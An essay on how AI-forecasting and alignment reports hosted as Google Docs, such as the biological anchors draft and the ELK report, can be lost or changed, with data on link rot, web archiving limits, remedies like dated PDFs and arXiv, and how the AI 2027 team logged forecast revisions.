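| Report | Latest sign that the Google Doc opens | Other official copy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Part 3, 17 October 2025 | None |
| Power-seeking AI | Undated copy, made after the arXiv version came out | arXiv |
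| ELK | 11 May 2026 | None |
| AGI and lock-in | None; the release post now links to Forethought | Forethought's page and a PDF |
| Takeoff speeds | Part 1, October 2025; Part 0, July 2024 | Web page, for Part 0 only |

A stored copy shows only that the file opened on the day somebody saved it. The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues opened in Google's mobile view in May 2026. The evidence that the biological anchors draft opened is a PDF export of Part 3. The other three parts probably have the same owner and settings, but Part 3 opening doesn't prove that they open too.

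The opening page of Part 3 links to 16 other files and folders hosted by Google, including the model's spreadsheets and notebooks. A PDF of Part 3 keeps the addresses of these files but not their contents, so anyone who saved only the four main documents would not have a copy of the working model.

Links to other companies' sites are more fragile. Cotra's mention of OpenAI's May 2020 demonstration of a code-writing model links to a video on Periscope, a live-streaming service that Twitter shut down in 2021, so that link is probably dead. Losing it would matter much less than losing a spreadsheet, because the forecast doesn't depend on the video.

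### Four ways to lose a report

A report can disappear if its owner deletes it or restricts access, if the owner's account closes, or if Google changes how its links work. Its text can also change while the address stays the same.

The owner of a Google Doc can delete it or restrict access to it in a few seconds. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014), a study of broken links in legal writing, gives the example of an author who decides that an argument was mistaken and takes it down. Cotra worried about her draft spreading too far, and could have ended public access to it at any time.

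A report can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because Google may delete a personal account and everything in it after two years without use. These deletions could begin on 1 December 2023 at the earliest. Reading one email or doing one search while signed in counts as use, and Google sends warnings first, so the files most at risk belong to people who have died or abandoned their accounts. Accounts set up through an employer or school are exempt.

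Documents owned by a work account can be lost when the account holder leaves the organisation. According to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, an administrator can transfer a departing employee's files to a colleague before deleting the account, and Google deletes any files that aren't transferred. The administrator then has 20 days to restore the account and recover the files, according to Google's *Restore a deleted user's Drive files*. Files in a shared drive are safer because they belong to the organisation and remain there when the person who wrote them leaves.

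On some smaller plans, removing an employee turns their account into a personal one, and they keep the files. The report stays online, but the organisation no longer controls it, and the two-year rule presumably applies to the account.

Documents can also be lost when an organisation closes. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Finnveden did most of the work on the lock-in report, shut down in 2024. Any report that existed only in an account there could have been lost unless someone moved it in time.

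Renaming an organisation is less dangerous. A Google Doc's address contains a code for the file but not the organisation's name, so Open Philanthropy could become Coefficient Giving without breaking links to its staff's documents. Those links could break if the organisation moved staff to new accounts and closed the old ones.

Such changes often cause more trouble on ordinary websites. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia first kept its documents on the United Nations website, and many articles in a Harvard human rights journal linked to them there. Zittrain and colleagues found that after the tribunal moved to its own site in 2001, all those links led to the new home page, so readers had to search for the documents again.

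Google has changed its links once since Cotra's draft came out. Google's *Drive file link updates* (2021) announced that the links to some files would gain a "resource key", an extra code, which Google began enforcing on 13 September 2021. People who had already viewed a file could keep using the old link, but new readers needed one with the key. Authors checking their own references could therefore find that every link worked even though new readers couldn't open the files.

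Archive Team's *Google Drive* attributes the change to partly predictable codes in older addresses, which made it easier to find files without having been given the link. The group, whose volunteers save endangered websites, expected the change to break at least millions of links across the web.

Google's link-sharing security update didn't affect the main documents. According to Google's *Manage the link-sharing security update for files*, files created in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides don't have a resource key. Cotra's draft also depends on folders and Python notebooks. That exemption doesn't mention them, but Google told customers that the update wouldn't affect anything shared since November 2017. The folder addresses in the October 2025 copy of Part 3 contain no resource keys.

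Uploaded PDFs, Word files and videos had no such general exemption, according to Stanford University's *Google Drive Security Update May Change File Sharing Access*. An author who put a PDF on Google Drive in 2016 for a more stable copy could have been worse off than one who left the report as a Google Doc.

Edits are the hardest kind of loss to notice, because the link still works and readers need an older copy saved elsewhere to see what changed.

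### Why web archives struggle with Google Docs

Web archives save pages using a crawler, a program that visits addresses and stores what they return. A simple web page returns its text, but the ordinary address of a Google Doc returns a JavaScript program that fetches the text and displays it. A crawler that doesn't run this program may save only an error message about JavaScript, so an archive can list a copy of a report that contains none of the report's text.

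Google also provides simpler versions of a document, including a mobile view and exports to PDF and HTML. A crawler that requested the HTML export of Christiano and colleagues' ELK report on 20 March 2026 saved 98 kilobytes of text, beginning with the title and authors.

This copy is much more useful than an error message, but it may be incomplete. Even if none of its 98 kilobytes were taken up by long web addresses, it would hold only about 16,000 words, which seems short for a report of more than 70 pages. The crawler may have cut it off. Links to other parts of the report lead to Google's live version, and links to outside websites pass through a Google redirect page and would stop working if Google retired that page.

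Text-only copies also lose the illustrations. Text taken from the mobile view in May 2026 still has the labels "Predicted observation" and "Human Judgment" from a table about the SmartVault, but not the pictures. A reader can follow most of the argument without them, though would have more trouble without the diagrams of the two Bayes nets.

Better crawlers open the page in a real browser. Archive-It, a web archiving service, can save Google Docs and Sheets this way if the user enters the address in exactly the right form. In some saved documents, readers have to close error messages that appear over the text.

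Archive-It's crawlers can't follow the links from a Google Drive folder to the documents inside it. The release post for Cotra's draft links to a folder, so a crawl that starts there would miss all four parts. A better starting point would be Part 3, which links directly to the others, with the crawler set to save linked pages as well.

### How often cited pages disappear

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, used "reference rot" to cover two problems. A link can stop working, which they called link rot, or the content behind it can change, which they called content drift. Several large studies have measured one or both:

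| Study | What the researchers checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zittrain and colleagues | Links in three Harvard law journals and in US Supreme Court opinions, with some pages read by hand | Over 70% of journal links and half of court links no longer led to the cited material |
| Klein and colleagues | Over 1 million web references in science articles from 1997 to 2012 | One article in five had reference rot, or seven in ten of those that cited web pages |
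| Pew Research Center | Just under 1 million web pages collected from 2013 to 2023 | A quarter had gone by October 2023 |

The 70 percent figure looks too high. Zittrain and colleagues made sure their *Harvard Law Review* sample had enough links with each type of error, so broken links made up well over half of the sample but only about a third of all the journal's links. They reported that 27 percent of the sampled links still led to the cited material. But about two thirds of all the journal's links returned a page, and 68 percent of the pages they checked in that group had the right material, which means about 45 percent of all the journal's links still worked. The Supreme Court result doesn't have this problem, because they checked every link that returned a page.

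The seven-in-ten figure from Klein and colleagues counts articles rather than links, and an article with more links is more likely to contain a bad one. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 11 percent of Wikipedia's reference links were dead, but 54 percent of its pages had at least one dead link.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether a web archive held a copy from around the time of the citation, since a later copy might have different text. Few Google Docs are likely to have such a copy. A paper that cites a Google Doc could therefore have reference rot by their standard even if the document still opens.

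In Pew's general sample, 16 percent of pages had disappeared from websites that still worked, and another 9 percent had disappeared because the whole website was gone. Google is unlikely to shut down Google Docs without warning, so there is little danger of losing these reports that way. The removal of individual reports is a much more relevant danger, because any owner can remove a file.

Pew didn't count pages whose text had changed, and such changes may be the bigger risk for a document that its author calls a draft. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) reviews a 2017 study in which Massicotte and Botter found link rot in 23 percent of the references in doctoral theses and content drift in about half.

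Older links are also more likely to have problems, and the five reports are still fairly young. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) examined links to data and methods in research papers and found problems with about 15 percent of the links from 2011 but under 5 percent of those from 2021.

Their survival so far is weak evidence that Google Docs is a safe place for them. About one in five of the web pages Pew sampled from 2021 were gone two years later. If four documents each had an independent one-in-five chance of disappearing, all four would still survive 41 percent of the time. These reports are also famous in their field, so somebody would probably complain if one went missing, a protection that an obscure Google Doc lacks.

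Web archives recover some of the pages that disappear. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* rechecked Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses. About 26 percent were dead, but the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public archive, had copies of 16 percent of the full set, so only one address in ten was lost completely. The recheck didn't examine what the copies contained, so a saved error message could have counted as a recovered page. The Internet Archive says it has trouble saving pages that rely heavily on JavaScript, so it probably archives Google Docs less reliably than the average page.

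### What each remedy saves

| Remedy | Effort | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated PDF | Minutes | Text, pictures and layout on one date | Disappears if its host does |
| Web archive copy | Minutes, if the crawler works | A copy the author doesn't control | May be incomplete |
| Repository with a DOI | An upload and a short form | A citable copy with a stable address | Separate from the discussion |
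| arXiv | Under an hour to over 100 hours | Every public version, numbered and dated | Moderators may refuse it |
| Forum post with the full text | Converting footnotes, tables and pictures | Searchable text next to the comments | The author can still edit it |
| Web page with a change log | Some work at every revision | What changed, when and why | Old text is lost unless the author also saves it |

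The obvious first step is to save a dated PDF. Jenny Mitcham, a digital archivist at the University of York, tested Google's export formats in *How can we preserve Google Documents?* (2017). Mitcham wrote that preservation is difficult because a Google document isn't really a file that an archivist can copy from place to place. When Mitcham exported a 56-page report, only the PDF kept the right page count. The Word version had 55 pages, the OpenDocument version 54 and the rich text version 60. Even in the PDF, some words had moved to a different page, which is another reason to avoid citing a Google Doc by page number.

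The PDF also left out all the comments. Word and OpenDocument files kept them but put some beside the wrong passage. The most complete record came from Google Takeout, a service that lets users download their own data. It produced a separate HTML file of every comment, including resolved ones, with names, dates and times.

Only a document's owner can export it this way. If Takeout still works as it did in 2017, the owners of the five reports could recover any comments still stored with the originals, even resolved ones, but would need the commenters' permission to publish them. No export format kept the revision history, so a PDF made today won't show how a report read in 2021 if it has been edited since.

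Perma.cc, which Zittrain and colleagues proposed for legal citations, saves a web page when the citing author or a journal editor submits its link, and returns a permanent address to print beside the original. Libraries share responsibility for the saved copies, so the copies don't depend on one organisation. But anyone citing a Google Doc would have to check that the saved page contains the report.

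Most authors would gain the most for their effort by putting a dated PDF in a repository on the day of release and continuing to edit the Google Doc. This would take little time and give other researchers a fixed text to cite. Cotra might have objected, because a repository would also have made the draft easier to find. A dated PDF in the same Google Drive folder would have preserved the 2020 wording without attracting more readers, although it could disappear along with the folder.

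### Should alignment research go on arXiv?

In 2022, a researcher argued on the AI Alignment Forum that many posts there could easily go on arXiv, and thought that posting one could take less than an hour. People would then find the posts through Google Scholar, and citations would accumulate in one place and attract more readers. A commenter had turned a forum post about Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it) into a paper, which was cited 7 times in its first year and 50 more times after that.

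Others found it much harder to turn a post into a paper. One person guessed that writing a forum post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting earlier reading and thinking. Converting it into a paper took 89 hours, and a colleague spent another 20 to 60. The colleague thought the added text, figures and citations improved it, but considered the time spent on margins and academic style a waste.

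arXiv doesn't accept everything either. Its moderators rejected a researcher's post about how neural networks suddenly learn to generalise, on the grounds that it was a blog post. The researcher had submitted a PDF printed from the web page. Commenters blamed the formatting, but arXiv also rejected a properly typeset version. The author of a long series on brain-like AGI had the same experience and used OSF, another repository, instead.

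One commenter recommended submitting work to arXiv only if it had taken more than 300 hours, to avoid annoying the moderators. The five reports would probably meet that threshold, and arXiv did accept Carlsmith's. But the threshold is about which work deserves a wide academic audience. A post that took ten hours to write also needs a stable copy if other papers cite it, and a general repository could provide one.

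Another commenter, who mostly agreed with the proposal, noted that some authors avoid publicity because they don't want to speed up AI development. They also called the ELK report "a bit rambly" and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years. Researchers were still using the report's terms more than four years later. Even if it had been replaced, readers would still have needed a stable copy because older papers cited it.

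Some people thought academics should copy the forums instead. *Publish or Perish*, a LessWrong post, encouraged researchers to write for academic audiences. A commenter who had recently moved from neuroscience called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but forum posts in public. This is a reasonable argument against relying on journals, but a weak one against arXiv, because researchers can post a paper there and discuss it on a forum the same day.

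### How newer forecasts record their revisions

A fixed copy preserves an old forecast, but readers can't learn from it that the author has since changed the forecast. *AI 2027* had a similar problem, although it was published on its own website. One of its authors apologised in 2025 for updating the timelines forecast without announcing it, a change the critic titotal had noticed.

Their later records are much better. News articles in late 2025 and early 2026 reported that the team had delayed its forecast, but several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. In response, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed two authors' forecasts by date and linked many of them to the original statements.

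Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, and to December 2030 by January 2026. These changes show that 2027 was never a confident prediction, and the team added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword to make that clear. It also changed the default settings on its forecasting website because journalists had mistaken Eli Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's.

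The list has gaps because the authors compiled it afterwards. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a guess based on a different question, and Lifland twice admits forgetting the exact reason for a change. A log kept from the start would have recorded the reasons at the time.

The AI Futures Project now publishes its revisions as separate dated posts, and has added a note to the January list pointing to a newer one. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains changes to the team's model and estimates that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Readers can still select other forecasting methods on the website and compare the results.

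Outsiders can check the forecasts because they are dated. *AI 2027 Update*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compared predictions from April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. It found that the authors had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland had then moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. Comparing only the first and last forecasts would have missed most of that movement.
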